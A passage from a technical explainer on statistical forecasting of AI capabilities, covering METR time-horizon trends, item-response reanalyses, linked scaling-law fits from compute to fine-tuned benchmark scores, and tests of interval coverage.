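| Two formulas | 2.92 | 1.20 |
| Two formulas, with breaks | 2.82 | 2.12 |
| Two formulas, with breaks and rises | 2.77 | 2.57 |

Adding breaks and rises helped on the curves that have them but hurt slightly on the rest. The team set the prior by eye to match real curves from various domains. If those included the test curves, the scores are somewhat too favorable.

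The prior excludes some changes of slope, which limits the intervals' use. When a training curve was falling where its hidden part began, the team never let its slope change again. They found such breaks too hard to predict, and including them led to excessive uncertainty and worse scores. The network's intervals for a steadily falling curve are therefore based on the current trend continuing. That is reasonable for scoring well on average, but a developer planning a much larger run may care most about the chance of a break.

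### Giving each task its own difficulty

Moss's 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, applies a single Bayesian model to METR's tasks, AIs and trend. It uses item-response theory, which exam designers developed to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. For an AI with ability θ and a task with difficulty b, the success rate p satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(θ − b)

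The discrimination k measures how sharply a task separates strong AIs from weak ones. In METR's own fit, the equivalent slope varies by AI. Moss lets it vary by task, as is usual in exam research, and connects difficulty to human time t:

b = c + m · ln t + u

Here u is a random term that makes some tasks harder or easier for AIs than others of the same length. The model also gives each AI a random deviation from the trend in ability, since AIs released on the same day may not be equally capable.

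Moss estimates that one standard deviation of u is equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in task length. A ten-minute task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is therefore as hard for an AI as a typical 47-minute task. At two standard deviations, it is as hard as a typical task more than 20 times as long. Length predicts difficulty on average but is a poor guide to any single task.

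The same kind of model can estimate how long tasks would take people. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from AIs' results on several benchmarks and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It uses this line to infer human times for benchmarks where nobody has timed people, and obtains a doubling time of about six months. The inferred times would be less reliable where the line bends, and Nguyen and Fithian found a bend between 2 and 30 minutes.

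### Four trends with nearly the same score

Moss fitted four curve shapes to the growth of ability over time. A straight line makes the time horizon grow exponentially. A quadratic makes growth accelerate, a power law allows growth faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating curve levels off. The newest AI in the data is GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

With the straight line, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. METR's estimate is also 4.3 months (131 days), with a bootstrap interval of 3.5 to 5.3. If growth is exponential, the close agreement between two quite different methods supports this estimate of the recent growth rate. Moss warns that the credible interval is too narrow because the model treats human times as exactly known.

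The shapes differed by at most about 6 points in ELPD-LOO, which estimates how well a model predicts results left out of the fit. That is less than 0.002 per pair across more than 3,000 pairs of tasks and AIs. But the shapes give very different forecasts. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches each threshold, with 95% credible intervals. Moss takes the 125-year threshold from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate coding.

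| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give mean dates that are 10 months apart for the first threshold and 31 months apart for the second. None of the intervals accounts for this difference.

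The predictive score is also a weak test of curve shape. Each left-out item is usually one AI's result on one task. The AI's results on the other tasks then already determine its ability, so the trend adds almost nothing to the prediction. Leaving out the newest AIs entirely and predicting their results from the older ones would be a much stronger test.

Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, replied that METR has data back to 2019. He guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted the shapes to all the data, and the scores differed by at most about 3 points. The older AIs introduced a kink that no single smooth trend followed well.

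Moss also tried a curve in which ability becomes infinite on a specific date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so an interval for it would only have restated the prior. AI coding assistants chose the priors for the main models. Moss judged these priors reasonable and did no sensitivity analysis, expecting the amount of data to make them unimportant. That is plausible for the average spread in task difficulty, which depends on 228 tasks. The curvature of the trend depends on a much smaller number of AIs, so its prior probably matters more.

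### The dispute over 80% horizons

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task. The two are equal at 50%, because the effects of harder and easier tasks cancel out. At 80% the marginal horizon is shorter, because a hard task can lower the success rate by far more than an easy one can raise it.

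Moss argued that METR overstates the length of tasks AIs can complete with an 80% success rate by about a factor of ten, because it reports typical rather than marginal horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported a horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss's model gives a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes.

In a reply under Moss's post, Kwa said METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt on tasks of a given length, including the unusually hard ones, and does not estimate average difficulty separately. Barry, who works with METR on statistics, agreed. He explained that in METR's simpler model, variation in difficulty flattens the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but doubted that it was truly marginal.

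Barry had built his own Bayesian model, using the marginal definition and METR's first set of tasks. For the best recent AIs, its 80% horizons were about twice as high as METR's. He suggested that Moss's 80% horizons were so low because Moss's model uses one spread for all tasks, including those whose lengths are only expert estimates. Errors in the estimates then look like real differences in difficulty. Barry calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed.

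The noise in the estimates can explain only part of the gap. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry found errors in expert estimates with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.9. Even if every task had an error of this size, removing it would only reduce the spread from 4.7-fold to 3.1-fold.

A rough calculation suggests that differences in discrimination between tasks also lower the marginal horizon. For an AI that he took to be Opus 4.5, Kwa read 80% horizons of about 110 minutes (typical) and 5 minutes (marginal) from Moss's plots, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. If the AI's 50% horizon is METR's 320 minutes and every task has the same discrimination, averaging over a 4.7-fold spread gives a marginal 80% horizon of about 57 minutes, much closer to 42 than to 5. Differences in discrimination probably account for the rest of the drop, because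 an AI's success rate on a task with low discrimination stays near one half over a wide range of abilities. A few such tasks can therefore keep the average below 80% until tasks become very short.

Barry's later checks also do not support a tenfold overstatement. Depending on the success curve, METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 could be up to twice as high, and noise in task lengths generally biases 80% horizons downward. With a correction for noise, four versions of the curve gave 74 to 90 minutes on all tasks, compared with METR's 70. Moss's definition of the marginal horizon is the right one for someone who will give an AI a random task, but the evidence favours METR's estimate.

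The dispute affects forecast dates less than it affects current horizons. Going from 0.8 to 21 minutes takes 4.7 doublings, or about 20 months at 4.3 months per doubling. In Moss's forecasts, the marginal definition delays the 125-year threshold by 20 months with a straight line and by about 11 months with an even mix of the two accelerating shapes.

### Averaging over shapes

If several shapes are plausible, an analyst can combine their forecasts:

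p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + …

Each p is the forecast distribution from one shape, and the weights w add up to 1. For the 125-year threshold, equal weights on the straight line and the quadratic give a 95% interval from about the third quarter of 2028 to the third quarter of 2033. This interval is five years wide, compared with 2.3 years for the straight line alone.

Choosing the weights is harder. One common method makes each shape's weight proportional to the exponential of its predictive score. A 6-point difference gives the best shape about 400 times the weight of the worst, even if most of the difference is noise. Stacking instead uses the weights whose combined forecast would best have predicted the left-out results. Both methods base the weights on accuracy within the range of the data, where the shapes are almost the same, so a tiny advantage there is little evidence about which shape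 will hold for ten more doublings.

A small weight on one curve shape can also determine the upper end of the interval. If the analyst gives the saturating curve more than about 2.5% of the weight, the 95% interval for the 125-year date has practically no upper end, because more than 2.5% of the probability is on never reaching 125 years. A model average is more useful when the analyst publishes the weights, the reasons for them and the forecast from each shape.

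Even within one family of curves, a single parameter can largely determine the forecast. Writing for METR, Kwa cites the AI Futures Project's model, in which one parameter controls how strongly growth accelerates. Changing it moves the predicted date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and Kwa notes there is little data on its value.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

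4.3 · (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months

Fifteen doublings would take Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to about 87 years of full-time work.

| r | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.8 years |
| 0.95 | 3.8 years |
| 1.00 | 5.4 years |
| 1.05 | 7.7 years |
| 1.10 | 11.4 years |

In the earlier example of eleven AIs released 100 days apart, fitting a quadratic to the log horizons would determine r only to within about 12%, so every row of the table would be consistent with the data. A prior that allowed only r = 1 would give the exponential forecast with a narrow interval, while a prior spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.1 would give a range of more than eight years.

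## Forecasting scores after fine-tuning from several linked fits

The trends in the last two sections come from released models, which developers had already fine-tuned. A developer planning a new run usually has only base models, trained to predict text with increasing amounts of compute. Fine-tuning trains a base model further, either on worked examples or by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful attempts. The developer can forecast the fine-tuned model's benchmark score by linking three fits. The first predicts loss from compute, the second predicts the base model's score from its loss, and the third predicts the score after fine-tuning. Each fit has its own error, so an interval that includes only the third fit's error is too narrow because it leaves out the errors in the forecast loss and base score.

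### How the errors combine

Suppose a base model's score p follows a logistic curve in its loss L:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 20 · (2.25 − L)

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. At a loss of 2.25 the score is 50%, and a change of 0.01 nats moves it by about five percentage points. If the forecast loss is 2.25 ± 0.05, the score could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, even if the curve is exactly right. That loss range is ±2.2%, narrower than the ±3.9% from the eight-run ladder.

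It is easier to combine the errors in log-odds, where they simply add and the score cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%. If ±0.05 is a 95% interval, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.0255 nats, or 0.51 in log-odds. Suppose also that models scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that fine-tuning adds 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The median forecast is then a log-odds of 1.0, or 73%. If the errors are independent, the total standard deviation is

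√(0.51² + 0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.77

A one-sided 95% upper bound, which the score should exceed only 5% of the time, lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median.

| Errors included | Standard deviation, log-odds | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning gain only | 0.50 | 86% |
| Loss only | 0.51 | 86% |
| All three, independent | 0.77 | 91% |
| All three, moving together | 1.31 | 96% |

At these bounds, the model would fail 14%, 9% or 4% of the questions. The difference could matter a great deal if the benchmark measures a dangerous ability.

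The errors would move together if, for example, a better data mixture lowered the loss, raised the score at any given loss and made fine-tuning more effective. They can also offset each other. A base model may solve a problem but fail to give its answer in the required format. Its score is then low for its loss, and fine-tuning adds more than usual because it teaches the format. A correlation of −0.5 between these two errors would lower the 91% bound to 89%. A developer who knows nothing about the correlations can use the 96% bound, which assumes the largest standard deviation that any correlations could give.

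### Simulating the whole chain

The sum above assumes normal errors and a gain that does not depend on the base score. The Jacobian formula from the section on resampling relaxes these assumptions only slightly, because it treats every curve as straight over the range of the errors. Simulation works more generally:

1. Resample the ladder's runs, refit the loss formula and forecast the loss at the target compute. Add the random noise of a single run.
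2. Fit the loss-to-score curve to the same resampled runs, using their measured losses. Put the forecast loss into this curve, and add a random residual for a new model's scatter around it.
3. Draw a fine-tuning gain from the spread among earlier models, and add it in log-odds.
4. For a forecast of a measured score, draw the number of correct answers the model would get on a test of the benchmark's length.
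5. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the 95th percentile as the upper bound.

Using the same resample in the first two steps preserves any correlation from shared runs. If every run in the ladder used the same data mixture, the developer has to draw correlated errors to account for the correlation that a change of mixture would cause.

The third step needs the spread of the gain for a new model, as in a prediction interval. Suppose eight earlier models gained 1.0 logit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the base score is known to be 50%. The standard error of the average gain is 0.18, which would give an upper bound of 79%. For a new model, the standard deviation is 0.5 · √(1 + 1/8) = 0.53, which raises the bound to 88%. Both bounds use the t multiplier for seven degrees of freedom, 1.895.

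### From loss to a benchmark score

In their 2024 work on task ladders, Bhagia and colleagues made forecasts in two steps, fitting loss against compute and then benchmark performance against loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this two-step method as the traditional approach. Bhagia and colleagues measured loss on the task itself instead of on general text. Ruan and colleagues proposed a different first step in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They based predictions on models' scores on standard benchmarks instead of training compute, which let them combine many model families. They also preregistered predictions and later compared them with results from newly released models. Someone forecasting a model that does not exist yet would still have to predict its standard benchmark scores from compute.

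Task scores often do not follow loss in a predictable way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The study classifies tasks but makes no forecasts, so it reports no prediction errors or intervals. It also counts sudden jumps as irregular. A logistic curve can describe a jump once the data include it, but a ladder of models that stops before the jump cannot show where it will occur.

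Details of the set-up also changed the trend. When loss was measured on web text, models trained on the RedPajama corpus appeared to improve sooner on a question-answering task than models trained on the C4 corpus. When loss was measured on code, the order reversed. A second study included ten of the same tasks, and three of them showed a different trend there. One of the three differed because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend.

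The link is more reliable when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 work on small-scale experiments relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they share pretraining data, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. A developer who changes the data mixture between the ladder and the large run therefore needs a wider error margin for this link.

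Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the error of this link alone. They fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 66 tasks, using models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and supplied the true loss of each model they tested. The average error was still 3.56 percentage points. On the standard tasks they list individually, the error ranged from 1.6 to 6.5 points. It was about four times as large for new model families as for repeat runs with a new random seed. The logistic forecasts had no intervals, but those from the neural network trained to replace them did.

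For comparison, the link's standard deviation of 0.3 in the worked example corresponds to an average error of about six points near a score of 50%. That is reasonable for a familiar family but may be too small for a new one. Hu and colleagues left out the step from compute to loss because it would have added a second source of error, but a real forecast has to include it.

### Test questions and the choice of metric

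A benchmark with n questions measures a success rate p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 73%, this is two percentage points for 500 questions and eight for 30, or 0.10 and 0.41 in log-odds. Adding these errors to the worked example leaves the upper bound for the measured score at 91% with 500 questions and raises it to 92% with 30. More questions would barely improve this forecast because the other errors are so large.

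Question noise causes larger errors when the analyst fits the curve, because small models often score near chance. Guessing on four-choice questions gives 25%, so the curve should start there. A small model may score 24% by bad luck, which leaves the log-odds of its improvement over chance undefined. Dropping such models would bias the curve upward at the low end. The analyst can keep them by fitting the curve to the counts of correct answers by maximum likelihood.

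Smoother metrics can help with the forecast but do not always remove sudden jumps. One such metric is the average probability that a model gives to the correct choice, which can improve before the model's top answer changes. However, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found sudden improvement with a probability-based metric on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on CommonsenseQA. Converting a forecast of the smoother metric into accuracy also requires another fit.

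The number of attempts matters too. The metric pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Item Response Scaling Laws* gives a rule from earlier work:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ u · k^(−v)

If a model solves 30% of problems on the first attempt, u is 1.20. Within 16 attempts, it solves 50% if v = 0.2, 59% if v = 0.3, and 67% if v = 0.4. Converting a pass@1 forecast to pass@16 therefore adds a fourth uncertain link.

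### How much fine-tuning adds

In the worked example, fine-tuning adds a similar amount to every model's score in log-odds. This pattern fails when base models score near zero. For example, base models rarely complete a software task because they cannot operate the required tools, yet some do well after fine-tuning. Fitting the fine-tuned score directly to the base model's loss avoids relying on the uninformative base score.

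Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested such a chain on chess. They trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces, and then used RL on puzzles. They fitted

score = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL/10²⁰)

Here f is the expected score after 10^20 FLOP of RL, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, C_RL. The gain depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T. A Chinchilla-style formula gave the loss L for models whose loss was unknown.

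Each of 36 runs was left out in turn, and its scores were predicted from the other runs. The typical error was 1.02 percentage points with the measured loss and 1.94 points with the predicted loss. If the two sources of error are independent, the loss forecast contributed √(1.94² − 1.02²) = 1.65 points, or 72% of the squared error. An interval that treated the loss as known would have been about half as wide as it should be.

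The true error is probably larger, because Shen and colleagues did not refit the loss formula when they left out a run. When they left out a whole model size, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest, which had 680 million parameters. The next largest had 200 million, so even a 3.4-fold extrapolation in size roughly tripled the error. They report these typical errors instead of an interval for each forecast score.

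The gain also depends on the metric and the difficulty of the test, so a gain measured on one test or metric poorly predicts the gain on another. RL steadily raised the share of puzzles that models solved on the first attempt, but for larger models the share solved within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. On easy puzzles, the strongest models were already close to their maximum, so the fitted gains were small. Shen and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they applied RL to 14 checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text.

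Adding a fit that uses the score after supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) but before RL may make the forecast worse. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found many cases in mathematics where a higher score at this stage did not lead to a higher score after RL. Loss on unseen reasoning examples and pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) with large k were better predictors, raising R² by up to 0.5. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise found that base models with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after RL.

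### Rankings are easier than scores

Some recent studies report very high correlations between tests of base models and performance after fine-tuning. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation above 90% for a test in which base models distinguish better responses from worse ones. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) compared ten base models with their fine-tuned versions. They took stronger models' successful attempts at coding tasks, found the step at which the software first passed its tests, and measured how much probability each base model gave to that step. The ranking of base models by this measure had a correlation of 0.964 with the ranking of their fine-tuned versions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

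With ten models, a rough 95% interval for that correlation is 0.85 to 0.99. The result supports choosing one base model over another, but a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models, so it can't give a range for a score. To forecast scores, the developer would have to fit a curve through the ten points and include the scatter around it in the interval.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the base models with the same recipe. The table compares the results with publicly reported scores for the same base models. Those reported scores come from each developer's own recipe and sometimes from different testing software.

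| Base model | Common recipe | Public score | Difference, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 28.5% | 38.8% | 0.46 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 53.1% | 60.5% | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2% | 69.2% | 0.35 |

The three models rank in the same order in both columns, but every public score is 7 to 10 points higher. The gap in log-odds is similar for all three, so most of it is a shared shift. Testing more models with the common recipe would give a more precise estimate of that recipe's average gain, but it would not reveal this shift.

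Even repeated fine-tuning of one model with one recipe gives varying results. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, made 1,500 runs with different random seeds for each task and each length of trial run. They modelled the remaining uncertainty as

variance = floor + K · c^(−α)

where c is the length of the trial. The floor is the part that no trial can remove. Suppose the gain's standard deviation is 0.5 after a short trial and would be 0.2 at the floor. With α = 1, a trial 16 times as long reduces it to 0.23. With α = 0.5, it falls only to 0.30. Luo and colleagues found fast decay for classifying sentiment and slow decay for arithmetic problems. These trials can narrow a forecast only after the base model exists. Before the large run, the developer has to include the full spread.

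### Fine-tuning small models to anticipate larger ones

A ladder of base models that all score at chance contains almost no information about when a larger one will succeed. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the task makes the improvement begin in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it earlier still. They modelled the score as flat until the loss falls to a threshold E, and as a straight line after that. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

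E(D) = k · (ln D)^a + C

They fitted this to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters. They then extrapolated D down to the few examples in a prompt to predict when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning.

On four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. When the strongest checkpoints were gradually left out, the fits could still predict the improvement about four times the compute in advance on two benchmarks and about twice the compute in advance on the others. An error of 0.1 nats can still be serious for a score forecast. On the logistic curve in the worked example, it would move a score from 50% to 88%.

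Snell and colleagues used MCMC with a uniform prior and reported intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A bootstrap gave similar results. For the difficult coding benchmark APPS, they predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval of 250 to 500 billion. They got these numbers by using the Llama 2 scaling law to convert a predicted loss into a model size. The interval covers uncertainty about the threshold, and accounting for any error in the scaling law would widen it. No Llama 2 model is large enough to test the forecast.

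Fine-tuned scores are useful in themselves to anyone concerned with what a model could do after fine-tuning. A developer can fine-tune every model in the ladder and fit the results directly against compute, as Nezhurina and colleagues did for an image-segmentation task. This replaces three linked fits with one, but it costs more, and the forecast applies only to the recipe the developer used.

### Upper bounds from released models

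Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also fit scores directly to pretraining compute, without intermediate links. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones, mostly of fine-tuned open models. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute should not exceed. To place the curve that high, their method penalizes a score above it 49 times as heavily as a score equally far below it. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves are at 83% for following instructions (IFEval), 56% for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 54% for hard mathematics problems.

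Each curve was fitted to one period and tested on models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%, so the share above it could be anywhere from zero to 4%, compared with the intended 2%. The tests covered only compute levels that both periods shared, so they did not check extrapolation to larger models.

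The curve is an upper bound for a typical released model. Many public fine-tuned models are small experiments, so a skilled team that works hard on one benchmark may have much more than a 2% chance of exceeding the bound. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a type of recipe rare in their data could reach higher scores. They give the curve's value at 10^24 FLOP without an uncertainty interval.

New methods are the largest problem for all these forecasts. In a separate model, Zhang and colleagues estimated how the 98% curve changed over time for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, it rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The rise in mathematics is 6.2 in log-odds, about 12 times the standard deviation of the fine-tuning gain in the worked example, though better pretraining and more training data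 also contributed to it. On newly evaluated models, the mathematics curve advanced mainly at the highest compute levels, where developers most need a forecast.

A method invented after the fit is likely to shift the gain for many models at once. The developer cannot estimate the size of that shift from the spread among earlier gains, but can calculate the effect of an assumed shift. If a new method added a further 1.0 in log-odds, the median in the worked example would rise from 73% to 88%, and the upper bound with independent errors from 91% to 96%.

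## Testing an interval and stating a bound

An interval may not account for a source of error that nobody notices until later results arrive. An analyst can look for such errors earlier by testing the whole procedure on cases with known answers, such as simulated scaling ladders, held-out runs or past forecasts. These tests also help the analyst decide how much to widen an interval before publishing it as a bound, for example on the longest task an AI is likely to complete by a given date.

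### Simulated ladders

Coverage is easiest to measure on simulated data, where the analyst knows the true curve:

1. Choose a curve and a noise level, and record the curve's value at the target.
2. Generate losses at the real ladder's sizes, including any errors that runs share.
3. Apply the full procedure, from dropping outliers to calculating the interval.
4. Record whether the interval contains the true value and, if it misses, on which side.
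5. Repeat about 1,000 times and calculate the share of intervals that contain the true value.

With 1,000 ladders, a coverage estimate near 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 95% from 90%. To test a prediction interval, the analyst checks whether it contains the result of a new noisy run at the target, rather than the curve's value there.

The choice of which curve to simulate from matters more than the number of repetitions. On the eight-run ladder, the t formula's coverage at 10^24 FLOP is exactly 95% if the truth is a straight line, but practically zero if the truth is the refitted Chinchilla formula with the same noise, because the line's forecast is then far too low. An analyst should therefore simulate from several curves that fit the real ladder about equally well, including some of a different shape, and report the lowest coverage.

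### Hiding the largest runs

Forecasters can test an interval on real data by fitting the curve to the smaller runs and predicting the larger ones. The table shows the same procedure for the noiseless Chinchilla ladder, with a straight line fitted to the five runs from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP.

| Hidden run (FLOP) | True loss | Forecast | 95% prediction interval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20.5 | 2.42 | 2.34 | 2.23–2.46 | −3.2% |
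| 10^21 | 2.31 | 2.16 | 2.04–2.29 | −6.2% |
| 10^21.5 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 1.87–2.14 | −9.7% |

The interval misses two of the three hidden runs. All the errors have the same sign and grow with distance, as expected if the curve has the wrong shape.

Random cross-validation would barely reveal this fault. It holds out runs at random, and most of these lie between runs that remain in the fit, so it mainly tests interpolation. Leaving out each of the eight runs in turn gives an average error of 2.6%, but the line fitted to all eight is 21% too low at 10^24. When the data include several readings from each training run, random selection also puts some readings from a run in the fit and others in the test, so an error they share makes the predictions look better than they are.

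Hiding the largest runs seldom tests a fit as far out as the real forecast extrapolates. In the table, the furthest prediction is 1.5 orders of magnitude beyond the largest fitted run, while the target at 10^24 is 2.5 orders beyond the largest run available. Testing at that distance would leave only three runs for the fit. If the analyst uses the hidden runs to choose between curves, those runs no longer provide an independent test of the chosen curve.

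For trends over time, the equivalent test is to fit a curve to early models and predict later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curve shapes and four measures of capability, repeating the test after adding each model to the fit. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was the prediction error within six months of the last fitted model. Moss's comparison of curve shapes did not include such a test.

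On three of the four measures, including METR's time horizons, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The two-line fit also relied on hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to start a second line.

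These tests measured the size of the errors, not coverage. An analyst could measure coverage with the same procedure by counting how many later results fall inside each curve's interval. But successive fits predict results for many of the same models, so one surprising result can cause a long series of misses.

### Coverage of a neural predictor

Coverage counts for scaling forecasts are rarely published. One is available for the neural network that Hu and colleagues presented in January 2026. The network takes token probabilities and benchmark scores from the first 20% of a training run and predicts the scores for the rest. It outputs five percentiles, including the 10th and 90th, which form an 80% interval.

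To train the network to predict percentiles, Hu and colleagues used the pinball loss. For a percentile τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, it is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

For the 90th percentile, τ is 0.9, so the loss for a forecast that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is lowest when 10% of outcomes lie above the forecast.

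The 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the measured scores. For a version of the network given only earlier scores, without token probabilities, the figure was 74.6%. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would need to be about 5% wider in the first case and 12% in the second to contain 80% of the scores. Both came much closer to their target than the network trained on simulated curves.

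The 77.6% coverage is an overall figure for tests on new random seeds, new training data, new model families and new tasks, so coverage could be lower for new families and higher for repeat runs. The network's task is also easier than forecasting a model that does not exist yet, because its input includes the beginning of each run. Good coverage at 80% does not establish that a 95% interval would have the right coverage, since that depends on rarer errors.

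Hu and colleagues suggest adding conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on cases left out of the fit. In its simplest form, the analyst ranks n such errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, as the half-width of a 95% interval. This needs at least 19 errors. The guarantee of 95% coverage holds only if the new case resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a model much larger than all of them.

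### Comparing old forecasts with later results

The most realistic test is to compare forecasts with what happened, but it takes many forecasts. If a forecaster has published 20 independent 95% intervals and their coverage really is 95%, the probability of three or more misses is 7.5%. If their coverage is only 80%, the probability is 79%. Few forecasters have 20 forecasts with known outcomes, and forecasts of the same trend tend to miss together.

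METR's old 95% interval, 162 to 223 days, was for the doubling time over 2019 to 2025, which METR estimated at 196 days. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The old interval corresponds to growth by a factor of 3.1 to 4.8 a year, and the new figure to a factor of 10.

METR's interval described how the average pace over 2019 to 2025 might change with an entirely new set of tasks. It was not a prediction interval for the pace in 2026, because it did not include the chance that progress would speed up afterwards. The gap therefore does not mean that METR calculated the interval wrongly.

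METR's own data already showed signs of faster growth. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, for which METR gave no interval. When METR replaced the newer models' horizons with results from the January 2026 suite, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after that update, says METR's original report raised the possibility, based on only six data points, of a doubling every three to five months. The post put current growth at about tenfold a year and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure is also tenfold a year, so on that evidence the slowdown had not begun.

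Forecasts of specific horizons are easier to score. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR employee reviewed a forecast made on 14 January 2026 for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. After METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, the writer called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

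In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a figure of up to 27 hours for public models, well inside the January range and far below the revised guess. But they measured it on new, harder tasks, whereas the writer was forecasting for tasks like those in METR's earlier suite, so it is hard to say which forecast was better. A forecaster can avoid this problem by naming the test that will settle the question and saying what happens if that test changes.

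### Choosing a side and a level

Turning an interval into a published bound takes four steps:

1. Choose which side matters and how often the bound may fail.
2. Add the sources of error that the fitted interval leaves out.
3. State the date, the kind of task and the level of effort that the bound covers.
4. Say when the bound lapses.

A developer worried about a dangerous ability needs an upper bound, and a company promising that a product will work needs a lower one. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound if outcomes fall above the interval as often as below it.

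The confidence level should depend on how large the harm is relative to the cost of preventing it. Suppose a precaution costs c and would prevent a harm of size H if the AI is above a danger threshold. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of being above the threshold exceeds c/H. If the harm is 20 times the cost, that probability is 5%, so the developer should act whenever the 95% upper bound is above the threshold. If the harm is 100 times the cost, the developer needs a 99% bound, which takes more bootstrap refits to estimate.

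### A one-year forecast from METR's January 2026 figures

In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (170 to 729) and the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (107 to 161). Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, so a forecast one year ahead is for November 2026:

320 · 2^(365/131) = about 2,200 minutes, or 37 hours

Expressing each error in doublings makes the two intervals easier to combine. The upper end of the interval for the starting horizon is log₂(729/320), or 1.19 doublings, above the estimate. At a doubling time of 107 days, horizons double 3.41 times in a year instead of 2.79, which adds another 0.62 doublings.

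| Source of error | Downward, doublings | Upward, doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 0.91 | 1.19 |
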